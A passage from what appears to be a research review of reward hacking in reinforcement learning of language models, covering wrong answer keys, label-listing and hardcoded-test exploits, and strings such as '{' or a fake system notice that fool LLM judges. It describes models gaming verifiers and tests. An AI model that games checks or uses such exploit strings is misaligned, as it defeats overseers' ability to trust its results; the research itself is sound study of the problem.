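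Zhu and Kang trained the same model on these problems with GRPO. When every key was wrong, accuracy on the MATH-500 test ended 9.0 per cent lower than with correct keys. Averaged across their benchmarks, the drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 per cent when a tenth were wrong to 9.8 per cent when all were. They found no threshold below which wrong keys were harmless and no point at which performance collapsed.

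Rewarding the phrase "reason step by" on every problem, by contrast, made the OLMo model's accuracy collapse. The models and tasks differ, but the results fit the claim. A wrong answer key on one problem does not help the policy earn reward on another, so the harm grows roughly with the number of wrong keys.

The policy's average reward during training was still 149 per cent higher with wrong keys than with correct ones. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation-bias loop, in which the model earns reward for answers it already tends to give, so it explores less and its errors become entrenched. This high reward does not show that an exploit spread, because the model was already likely to give these wrong answers when training began.

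Much of the damage was a failure to learn, since training on entirely wrong keys gave results similar to rewarding any answer in the required box. But some harm carried over to new problems. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model solved up to 6.1 per cent fewer problems than the starting model. Its reasoning was also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 1,343 after training with correct keys. A tendency to stop reasoning early could transfer to new problems, even though the wrong answers themselves could not.

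Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, explain why a model can get better at solving problems whose answer keys are wrong. They call a wrong key active if the policy can produce the rewarded answer, and inactive if it cannot. Problems with inactive keys contribute no updates. When half of the keys were wrong, accuracy at first rose at a similar rate on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems, but later fell behind on the mislabelled ones.

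Their explanation is cross-prompt transfer from the well-labelled problems to the mislabelled ones. They derive the share of wrong keys that training can tolerate before the wrong answers win:

ρ_c = γG_c / (γG_c + G_n)

Here G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, and γ is a lower bound on the average inner product between the gradient of a correct answer to a correctly labelled problem and that of a correct answer to a mislabelled one. If the advantages are equally large, the tolerable share is one third when γ is 0.5 and about 9 per cent when γ is 0.1.

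The theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more likely than the rewarded wrong one. This assumption is probably false for many of the problems in Zhu and Kang's experiment, because they took the wrong keys from the model's own mistakes. Yang and colleagues also chose each active wrong key from the policy's current outputs during training, so a problem could reward a different mistake each time it returned. Yang and colleagues' experiments are therefore weaker evidence about lasting errors than Zhu and Kang's.

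Mistakes in real answer keys, each tied to a single question, also reduce accuracy in larger models. Zhu and Kang found errors in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected them. Five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 per cent less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. This comparison does not show whether the models learned any particular wrong query.

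### Listing the labels

Some exploits spread like a universal one even though they produce a different output on every task. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied puzzles in which the model must find a rule. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars and labels each train eastbound or westbound. If train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a valid rule is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the submitted rule labels the listed trains correctly.

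A policy can satisfy this verifier without finding a rule, by answering "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". The accepted list changes with every puzzle, so one puzzle's list would normally fail on the next, but copying the labels from the prompt works on all of them. To detect such answers, Helff and colleagues rename the trains and cars while keeping the colours and other properties the same. A real rule still gives the right labels after the renaming, but a list of the old names does not.

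They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and the other with the renaming check built into the reward. In the first run, the scores from the original verifier and from the renaming check rose together until about step 250. After that, the original verifier's score kept climbing while the score under the renaming check stalled, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the two scores never separated. There was only one run per verifier, but the runs differed only in the reward.

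This is almost the reverse of Zhang's result. The errors rewarded by the leaky MBPP tests were common from the start and did not spread, whereas listing labels was probably rare at first. A closely related model, the released Olmo 3 7B, never listed labels in 1,000 puzzles, which suggests a rate below about 0.3 per cent. It also found few valid rules, solving 30 per cent of the easiest group of puzzles and none of the hardest. With so little reward available from valid rules, an exploit that works on every puzzle has a large advantage under the growth equations.

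Commercial models show a similar pattern. GPT-5 nano listed labels on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles and on none of the easiest 250. It listed some openly and disguised others as rules that named the individual cars of the eastbound trains. Across all the models Helff and colleagues tested, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 from the easier half. Models trained without RLVR produced no shortcuts, although Helff and colleagues had to presume how developers trained the closed models. Olmo 3.1 32B, which had more RLVR than Olmo 3 32B, produced 13 shortcuts, while the earlier model produced none.

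### Hardcoding the visible tests

Hardcoding works the same way in programming tasks. If the policy can see the tests, it can write a program that recognizes their inputs and returns the expected outputs. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives two examples from models after reinforcement learning. One model had to write a function that finds the largest divisor of n smaller than n. The tests used only 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, so the model wrote a function that returned 1 for every input, with a comment that it was overriding the implementation to make the test pass. On another task, a different model wrote a program that returned stored answers for the two lists in the tests and 0 for any other input.

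These hardcoded programs would fail on almost any other task, so they look as specific as Zhang's wrong programs. But Zhang's policies wrote ordinary attempts that happened to pass weak tests, and a search of the false positives from all three model families found no sign of hardcoding. A hardcoding policy reads the answers from the tests, which it can do on every task that shows them.

*X-Coder* (2026), which trained a model on synthetic programming tasks, provides evidence that the habit of hardcoding carries over to evaluation problems. A manual check of 700 programs that the trained model wrote for 175 such problems found 56 that hardcoded sample inputs and outputs and four that returned a constant or a similarly empty guess. Of these 60, 59 failed every hidden test and the other also contained a correct general solution, so the model gained nothing by hardcoding. A wrong program learned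 for one training task could not produce this pattern. The count covers only the trained model, so it doesn't show how much of the habit came from reinforcement learning.

### Which errors belong to one task

Listing labels and hardcoding visible tests are universal exploits, even though the output text differs from task to task, because the policy can work out the rewarded output from the prompt. Every train puzzle contains its own labels, and every coding task with visible tests contains the answers to those tests. Copying them produces an accepted output for each prompt, so a reward on one task reinforces behaviour that also earns reward on the others.

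The policy cannot tell from a prompt which bug three weak tests will miss or which wrong number an answer key contains. It can earn these rewards only if it already makes the matching mistake or happens to try it. Wrong answer keys and natural gaps in test suites therefore have instance-specific effects on learning, apart from side effects such as the shorter reasoning that Zhu and Kang observed.

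An audit that measures the acceptance rate by matching identical wrong strings would classify the exploit as instance-specific, because the string differs on each train puzzle, although listing labels works on every puzzle. The audit would need to group outputs by the procedure that produced them. Helff and colleagues' renaming check does this for the train puzzles, because every list fails it for the same reason.

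## Experiments on how often the starting model produces the exploit

An exploit's acceptance rate and its propensity should both affect how soon a policy learns it. To test this, Lyu and colleagues set the propensity of 14 exploits by hand, measured how often seven real judges accepted each one, and predicted before training which exploit the policy would learn first.

### Fourteen exploits and seven judges

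The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on maths problems with whole-number answers. The only reward came from an LLM judge. A rule-based checker recorded whether each answer was actually correct, but its results did not affect training.

Thirteen of the exploits come from a study of maths verifiers by Huang and colleagues (2026), and the last is the opener "Thought process:" from Zhao and colleagues. None contains mathematics. They include a lone "{", the word "True", 1,000 random characters, a claim in French that the answer is correct, and a fake system notice with an order for the grader to say yes. An output counts as an exploit only if the pattern dominates it, so outputs with a boxed answer or real working don't count.

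Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges, ranging from a small specialised verifier to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used four core judges for their main tests and kept three aside to see whether the results carried over. Six of the seven graded the policy's ordinary answers with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy (they did not measure the seventh), but the judges differed far more in how often they accepted the exploits. xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each exploit on at most 0.4 per cent of the 471 test problems. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "{" on 84.7 per cent and almost no other exploit. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, the most vulnerable, accepted several strings on most problems.

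### Setting the propensity

Only 19 of 174,760 outputs from the original model contained a string from any of the 14 families. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of these strings would reward about 0.03 exploits per step of 256 outputs on average.

Lyu and colleagues therefore raised the propensity by fine-tuning the policy before reinforcement learning. They trained it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploit strings. Each exploit made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4.0 per cent of the examples, and they rotated these percentages across three starting models so that each exploit's percentage was different in each model. A given judge accepts "{" equally often from all three models, but the models write it at very different rates, so the effect of propensity can be separated from that of the acceptance rate.

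They then sampled 4,000 outputs per starting model and problem set to measure the propensities, and calculated each exploit's exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × propensity × acceptance rate

Exposure is the number of rewarded copies of an exploit to expect per training step at the start. In one later run, for example, the policy wrote "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct" in 2.13 per cent of its outputs, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted this authority claim on 61 per cent of problems. The exposure was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.33 rewarded copies per step.

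Only 0.59 per cent of the same policy's outputs contained a second string, a claim that certain theorems prove the answer correct. The judge accepted this proof claim on 90 per cent of problems, so its exposure was about 1.4. The policy learned the authority claim first, at step 60, although an audit of the judge alone would rank the proof claim as the greater danger.

### Which exploit the policy learned first

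Of the 36 main runs, 24 use the core judges, nine use the held-out judges, and three are controls that start from a policy fine-tuned without any exploit strings. For each core judge, there are runs on both hard and easy problems from all three starting models.

An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first to do so had the highest exposure (acceptance rate multiplied by propensity) of the 14 exploits. It had the highest acceptance rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it had neither.

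Lyu and colleagues also calculated how well each measure separates exploits that took hold from those that did not, across all pairs of a core run and an exploit. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that took hold scores higher than a randomly chosen one that did not, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the acceptance rate, 0.847 for propensity and 0.379 for the judge's ordinary accuracy. The value for accuracy was below 0.5 because policies in these runs tended to exploit the more accurate judges.

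The lead of 0.037 over the acceptance rate looks small, although its 95 per cent interval, 0.020 to 0.055, excludes zero. Only nine of the 336 pairs involve an exploit that took hold, and many of the others are easy to rule out because the judge never accepts the string. The 12 to 6 count is more informative about choosing between plausible exploits, but the 12 runs start from only three fine-tuned models, and runs from the same model share their propensities.

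Exploit strings also made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than anyone would expect by accident. For six further runs, Lyu and colleagues built six new starting models with only two exploits planted in each, together making up 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples. They chose pairs that exposure ranked differently from either the acceptance rate or propensity, and recorded their predictions before training.

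| Run | Judge | Exploit | Propensity | Acceptance rate | Exposure | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | 60 |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | never |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Authority claim | 2.16% | 61% | 3.37 | 50 |
| 2 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 0.39% | 90% | 0.89 | 70 |
| 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | 40 |
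| 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | 50 |
| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | "{" | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | 40 |
| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | "Thought process:" | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | 170 |
| 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | 60 |
| 5 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | never |
| 6 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Proof claim | 1.59% | 90% | 3.66 | 50 |
| 6 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Fake system notice | 2.02% | 30% | 1.55 | never |

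In all six runs, the policy learned the exploit with the higher exposure first. The judge accepted that exploit less often than the other one in the first four runs, and the policy wrote it less often in the last two.

These runs test the ranking by exposure only where the two exposures differ by a factor of at least two. Lyu and colleagues dropped an earlier pairing because, given the measured propensities, exposure and propensity did not reliably rank the exploits differently. How well exposure ranks two exploits with nearly equal exposures remains open.

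In four other runs, Lyu and colleagues imitated a developer patching a judge by repeating earlier runs with a rule that rejected one exploit. In the two runs that blocked the exploit with the highest acceptance rate, the first exploit to emerge was the same as before. In the other two, blocking the first exploit delayed the onset of hacking by only 10 and 20 steps, because another exploit took its place. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of the four runs, while the acceptance rate did so in none.

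### How exposure predicts the onset

Doubling the first exploit's exposure roughly halves the number of steps before its onset, consistent with the 1/p law from the growth equations. The slope of log onset against log exposure is −1.03, and the fitted line puts onset at about step 140 for an exposure of 2 and step 67 for an exposure of 4.

For each later prediction, Lyu and colleagues also recorded a 90 per cent prediction window for the onset, from roughly half to twice the predicted step. The onset fell inside the window in all nine runs where exposure correctly predicted the first exploit. In the six runs with two exploits, the onset always came early, at 0.62 to 0.73 times the predicted step, possibly because fewer exploits competed for the reward.

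Exposure predicts which exploit becomes common first better than it predicts the proportional growth in an exploit's share. Early in training, that growth was almost uncorrelated with exposure (−0.04) and weakly correlated with the acceptance rate (0.28). An exploit that starts at 4 per cent has a head start over one that starts at 0.4 per cent, even if the rarer one doubles faster.

### Whether one rewarded output is enough

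A universal exploit needs at least one rewarded output before it can spread, but the exploits that came first in the main runs had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before onset. In the runs with two exploits, the range was 378 to 670. A further test used a judge altered to accept any answer outside a box, and the policy began to exploit it at step 150, after about 300 accepted outputs.

Lyu and colleagues also ran the original policy, without any planted strings, against R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, which accepts "{" on 63 per cent of problems. Five of the policy's 76,800 outputs were exploits. No exploit took hold there or in the three control runs, which used the most vulnerable judge. In these experiments, then, an exploit needed at least one rewarded output to take hold, but one was not always enough.

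The number of rewards before onset depends on how the experiment defines onset. A rise of five percentage points shows up late, and the first few rewards may already have made the exploit slightly more likely. The number also depends on the step size, since larger updates should need fewer rewards. The figure of several hundred is for this policy at this learning rate.

The fitted line gives a rough estimate of how far the original policy was from finding an exploit. At an exposure of 0.03, the predicted onset is near step 11,000, but the run lasted only 300 steps. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It also ignores the policy's improvement at the task during those steps, which would probably reduce the exploit's advantage.

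The number of rewards also helps explain why instance-specific exploits spread poorly. A run produces about 34 outputs per prompt, so an exploit that works on only one prompt can earn at most about 34 rewards. The comparison with the several hundred rewards is imperfect, because those produced a rise on new problems, and changing behaviour on one prompt may take fewer.

### Why hard problems matter

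In the main runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None took hold on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even at exposures of up to 9.4. Of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, seven pairs showed exploitation on the hard set alone and none showed it on the easy set alone.

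Judges accepted an average of 14.7 per cent of exploits on both sets, so the difference comes from the rewards the other outputs earned. In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 per cent of all outputs on hard problems and 61 to 67 per cent on easy ones. At these rates, the group formula gives an accepted exploit an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones, a ratio of about 2.6. If the formula did not divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, the advantage would still be about twice as large on hard problems as on easy ones.

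That ratio covers only the accepted copies, and including the rejected ones makes the contrast sharper. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepts "Thought process:" on 61 per cent of problems. If we take the middle of each range as the acceptance rate of other outputs, the phrase gets an average advantage of about +0.98 on hard problems and −0.06 on easy ones, where the sharing threshold predicts no gain.

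The same effect explains the one wrong prediction in the patched-judge runs. Exposure predicted that the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30 per cent of problems, would come first. But the judge accepted 26 per cent of everything the starting policy wrote, so the notice was barely better than average. Its average advantage was (0.30 − 0.26)/√(0.26 × 0.74), or about 0.09, against 0.80 for the authority claim. The notice stayed flat, while the authority claim, third by exposure, came first.

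Exposure counts rewards but not rejections. Lyu and colleagues also tried multiplying propensity by average advantage. This score raised the AUROC on the core runs from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking the flat exploits on easy problems lower. It still ranked the authority claim second in the run that exposure predicted incorrectly.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets drawn from one source. Difficulty is the likelier cause, given the advantage calculation, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the sources.

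### Later takeovers

The first exploit to take hold does not always last. In runs 2, 3 and 4 of the table, the second exploit rose 20, 10 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In each run, the judge accepted the second exploit more often than the first, although the second exploit's exposure at the start was only 0.89 to 1.46.

Once the first exploit fills most of a group, the group's average reward approaches that exploit's acceptance rate. If that exploit is "{", which the judge accepts 69 per cent of the time, another copy of it then has no advantage on average over the rest of the group. "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86 per cent of the time, still has an advantage. The second exploit can replace the first only if the policy still produces it occasionally. In run 1, the proof claim had the higher acceptance rate, but the policy had stopped producing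 it, so the authority claim stayed.

In six runs, a later exploit replaced an earlier one, and each time the later exploit had the higher acceptance rate. The starting model's propensity to produce an exploit therefore has the most influence on which exploit comes first, while the acceptance rate has more influence on which one lasts.

### Judges that policies exploited without planted strings

Lyu and colleagues needed fine-tuning to make their policy write exploits often enough. Other policies found them unaided.

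Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem with "Thought process:" when one of their runs collapsed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without instruction tuning, on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, rather than GRPO. Output length fell below 30 tokens, and the policy moved sharply away from its starting point. On 5,000 separate questions, the trained model answered "Thought Process:" 94.26 per cent of the time and "Let's solve this problem step by step." another 3 per cent. The judge approved about 90 per cent of these empty replies.

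The judge's acceptance rates don't explain why the policy settled so completely on one phrase. On the GSM8K problems, this judge accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step.", a lone colon and "Solution" at rates within half a percentage point of its rate for "Thought process:". When acceptance rates are this close, training should favor the phrase that the policy wrote most often at the start. This remains a conjecture, because Zhao and colleagues did not report starting frequencies and their training questions came from a different dataset. The policy generated at most about 120,000 outputs, not vastly more than the 76,800 in a run by Lyu and colleagues, so a larger search is unlikely to be the whole reason that it found an exploit.

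Huang and colleagues found that a judge that does worse in an audit can be safer to train against than one that does better. Lyu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B often accepted meaningless answers in their tests, but their policy did not exploit it and instead exploited R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a more accurate verifier fine-tuned from that model. Gupta and Joshi report that the reward from the fine-tuned verifier diverged from true accuracy near step 450.

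Lyu and colleagues reproduced the ordering with their planted strings. On hard problems, policies from the same three starting models exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs but exploited its parent in only one. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "{" on 63 per cent of problems, and its parent accepted it on 13 per cent. The lowest exposure at which any exploit took hold in the main runs was 1.92. The parent's highest exposure rose above that value only in the run where the policy exploited it.

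Repeated runs with the same judge show how much the outcome depends on luck. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge. Each run had 500 steps of 16 outputs, or 8,000 in total. They called a run collapsed if the judge rewarded at least 200 wrong outputs.

| Policy | Judge and problems | Runs | Collapsed |
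|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B, MATH | 10 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B, GSM8K | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B fine-tuned to reject such answers, MATH | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen3-30B fine-tuned to reject such answers, GSM8K | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B, MATH | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | General-Verifier | 5 | 5 |

Across the 20 runs with the original judge, 88 per cent of the rewarded wrong outputs were empty. An empty output is also the shortest exploit a policy can write. Gupta and Joshi report that the collapsed MATH runs had mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

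The threshold for a collapse is low, at 2.5 per cent of outputs, and the collapses vary in severity. In one of the three on GSM8K, the judge rewarded 5,629 wrong outputs, and the policy was writing nothing by the end. In the other two, the judge rewarded 236 and 275 wrong outputs, and about 80 per cent of the rewarded outputs were still correct. On MATH, half of the runs ended with outputs averaging fewer than 30 words.

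All ten MATH runs used the same policy, judge and problems, but five collapsed and five did not, so the difference was due to chance. One run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe.

The remaining comparisons fit the idea that it matters both how often the policy produces an exploit and how often the judge accepts it. With a judge fine-tuned to reject meaningless answers, the number of rewarded empty outputs fell from 11,594 to 74. With the larger policy, which solved more of the problems, the judge rewarded between 96 and 191 wrong outputs per run. The hard-problem effect predicts less exploitation by a stronger policy, although three runs can't establish it.

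Omni-Judge, by contrast, had a serious flaw that the policy never exploited. On 99 per cent of MATH problems, the judge accepted as correct at least one string from a large collection that imitated chat formatting. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy never wrote such strings during training, the judge rejected its empty and nonsensical outputs, and the run did not collapse.

All five runs against General-Verifier collapsed, and the judge wrongly rewarded about half of all outputs. It had seemed the safest judge in the same audit, where it accepted each string from that collection on at most 4 per cent of problems, but the audit did not test unfinished solutions. When the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, General-Verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved it. A small policy often fails to finish a solution, so the policy did not need to discover the exploit.

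An audit may also miss an exploit because it tests the judge in the wrong way. Zhao and colleagues tested ten strings and found that General-Verifier accepts one of them, a single blank space, on 66.8 per cent of MATH problems. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li and colleagues recorded no acceptances for the same ten strings, probably because they read the verdict from the judge's first token, whereas General-Verifier writes an explanation before its verdict. Lyu and colleagues avoided the problem by giving each judge the same prompt and settings in the audit as in training.

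### Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also teach a model an exploit by accident. *Countdown-Code* trained models on puzzles that ask for an arithmetic expression that uses each given number once and equals a target. The model returns two files, one with its solution and one with the test that checks it. It can pass without solving the puzzle by making the test always return true or by changing the target. Either exploit works on every puzzle, so their acceptance rates are the same, and the model's propensity for each should determine which one it learns.

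Reinforcement learning alone led to hacking in only two of eight models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The other six improved at the puzzles. The experimenters then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, including roughly 190 (about 1.2 per cent) in which o4-mini had cheated.

After this small dose of fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Reinforcement learning then brought the behaviour back in some. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80 to 90 per cent during training, while Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The models may have differed in their propensity to hack before reinforcement learning, but we can't tell from a small sample because a rate of one in a thousand looks like zero.

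The examples also seem to have influenced which exploit the policy used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, rewrote the test file in essentially all of its hacks. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, changed the target in all of its hacks and never touched the test file. Differences in how often the models produced each exploit at the start of reinforcement learning would produce this contrast, but it may have other causes because the models themselves differ.

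A second experiment fine-tuned three small models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 per cent contained hacks. All three models began hacking latest when the share was 5 per cent. Llama-3.2-3B reached a final hacking rate of about 80 per cent at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached about 19 per cent at the lowest share and 45 to 52 per cent at the higher two.

The dose test in the judge experiments gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In the core runs, exploits took hold in none of 112 cases at a dose of 0.3 per cent, two of 112 at 1.2 per cent and seven of 112 at 4.0 per cent. Lyu and colleagues report a 5.6 per cent probability of a trend this strong arising by chance.

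Both studies directly change how often the starting model produces the exploit. This makes them better evidence than the order in which exploits emerged in CHERRL, the environment with planted judge biases, where the features differed in many ways at once. But an exploit learned from examples may not behave like one that a model finds by chance, because fine-tuning can make the exploit more frequent and also teach the model that it is an acceptable way to answer.

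### A policy that would not learn to hack

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports an attempt that largely failed. The group built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. The exploits range from inserting a particular string as a comment to altering the test inputs while the program runs. Hints in the problem descriptions make it possible to work out each exploit.

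They trained mainly the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 models, varied the hyperparameters and the mix of exploits, and tried giving the model feedback on a first attempt. Hacking rose very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told the model to look for exploits. In the run they show, the reward grew about five times as fast as the gap between the flawed and secure verifiers' scores. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at the task, with bugs that weak tests missed.

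EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalise a tendency to hack from one coding problem to another. To investigate, it fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of 26 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS 20B used exploits in about 25 per cent of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5 per cent.

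The design of the problem set may also contribute. If the 26 kinds of exploit are spread evenly, each works on about 29 problems, or 4 per cent of the set. A policy that learns to insert the right comment for one kind gains nothing on the other 96 per cent. To hack widely, it would have to learn something more general, such as reading the description for hints about the verifier. That requires transfer between problems, which EleutherAI found to be weak in Qwen 3. In *Countdown-Code*, where a single exploit worked on every puzzle, Qwen3-8B did learn to hack, but only after fine-tuning had shown it examples.

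## What the length of an exploit in tokens changes

Exposure, which has no term for length, predicted which exploit a policy would learn first. The usual training objective has no such term either. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) write it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* as the expected reward over prompts and outputs, so an accepted output earns the same reward whether it has three tokens or 3,000.

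Length can still matter indirectly. It affects how often the starting policy writes an exploit, how strongly the loss function reinforces each token, and whether honest attempts finish before the trainer cuts them off.

### Length and starting probability

A string's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so longer exploits tend to be rarer, but a few unlikely tokens can lower the probability more than many likely ones. Five tokens with a probability of 0.05 each give about 0.0000003, while forty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give about 0.00013. In a run of 76,800 outputs, the policy should write the forty-token string about ten times without any reinforcement, but it would write the five-token string in only about one run in 40.

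An empty output is just the end-of-text token, so the policy has to sample only one unlikely token to produce it. This may help explain why most of the rewarded wrong outputs in the *AdvJudge-Zero* runs were empty.

Lyu and colleagues tested whether the product of an exploit's token probabilities is the right measure. They replaced each exploit's measured propensity with the likelihood of its string under the starting policy and multiplied that by the acceptance rate. This score separated exploits that took hold from the rest as well as the measured frequencies did, with an AUROC of 0.976 against 0.974. When they used the average likelihood per token instead, the AUROC fell to 0.543, close to chance. The average doesn't account for length. Five tokens with probability 0.5 each have a lower average than forty with probability 0.8, yet the policy writes the five-token string over 200 times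 more often.

The product applies to one exact string, but many exploits are behaviours that many different strings can produce. A policy may solve a problem half the time even though any particular 300-token solution is extremely unlikely. Similarly, one of the 14 planted exploits was a string of 1,000 random characters, different for every problem. No single string would recur, but the policy could still learn to write gibberish.

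Examples in the training data can also cancel the effect of length. Lyu and colleagues planted strings ranging from a single symbol to 1,000 characters, and in every starting model, the strings planted in a larger share of examples were more likely to be written. When 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples were "{", the policy wrote it in about 2.5 per cent of outputs. A full sentence claiming that advanced algorithms had confirmed the answer, planted in the same share of examples, appeared in about 2.1 per cent.

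### Dividing the loss by length

The original version of GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each output before it combines the outputs. Leaving out the clipping, the update for a group of G outputs is:

(1/G) Σᵢ (Aᵢ/Tᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(token t of output i)

Here Tᵢ is the number of tokens in output i. Dividing by Tᵢ gives each token of a short output a larger update than each token of a long output with the same advantage.

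Liu, Chen and colleagues' Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. In practice it divides every output by the same constant, such as the maximum length. The GRPO variant in *DAPO* (2025) keeps the normalized advantages but divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally.

Suppose the verifier rewards two outputs in a group of eight, a 10-token exploit and a 500-token correct solution. The other six are failed attempts of 500 tokens each. The table gives the weights the three versions put on the two rewarded outputs. The numbers are comparable only within a row, because the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

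| Loss | Each token of the exploit | Each token of the solution | Whole exploit | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 0.020 | 0.0004 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.94 | 47 |
| DAPO | 0.00046 | 0.00046 | 0.0046 | 0.23 |

Original GRPO gives the exploit and the solution equal total weight, while Dr. GRPO and DAPO give the solution 50 times as much. That extra weight does not favour the solution at the first token, where the policy often commits to an exploit by writing "{" instead of the opening words of a solution. Dr. GRPO and DAPO weight the first token of every output by advantage alone, while original GRPO gives the exploit's first token 50 times the weight of the solution's.

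For an exploit whose later tokens follow almost automatically from the first, being 10 tokens long instead of 500 works like a learning rate 50 times larger. Under the growth equations, a 10-token exploit would then take off at the same time as a 500-token exploit that starts 50 times more common. The Adam optimiser would probably shrink the shorter exploit's advantage, since it reduces the influence of gradient size.

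The comparison changes if every token of the string is uncertain. If the tokens are equally uncertain and their gradients are unrelated, one reward raises the string's total log-probability by the same amount under original GRPO, whatever its length. Under Dr. GRPO and DAPO, the increase is proportional to length, so the probability of a longer string grows faster once the policy has found it, though longer strings are also harder to find.

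Dividing by length also magnifies penalties on short responses. A rejected 10-token exploit is penalized 50 times as much per token as a failed 500-token attempt with the same advantage. Original GRPO should therefore make a short exploit grow or shrink faster, with the sharing threshold determining which.

Experiments with ordinary verifiers confirm that the division affects what policies write. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on MATH problems. With GRPO, its outputs kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute part of this growth to the weak penalty on long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO limited the length of outputs and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) likewise found that wrong outputs tended to be longer than correct ones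 in Qwen3-1.7B trained with GRPO.

The same division can also push a policy towards outputs that are too short. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), which trains a model to detect objects in crowded images, estimates that a token in a short output gets about ten times the weight of one in a long output. Shorter outputs were also more likely to have a positive advantage early in training. The paper argues that these effects together teach the model to list fewer objects, so it adopts Dr. GRPO's constant.

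Shrinking outputs do not prove that a model has found an exploit. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, keeping the other settings identical. GSPO is a variant that compares old and new probabilities for whole outputs and still divides by length. Outputs grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. Adding harder maths problems to the training data reversed the shrinkage under GSPO, which suggests that output length depends on the length of the rewarded solutions as well as on the loss.

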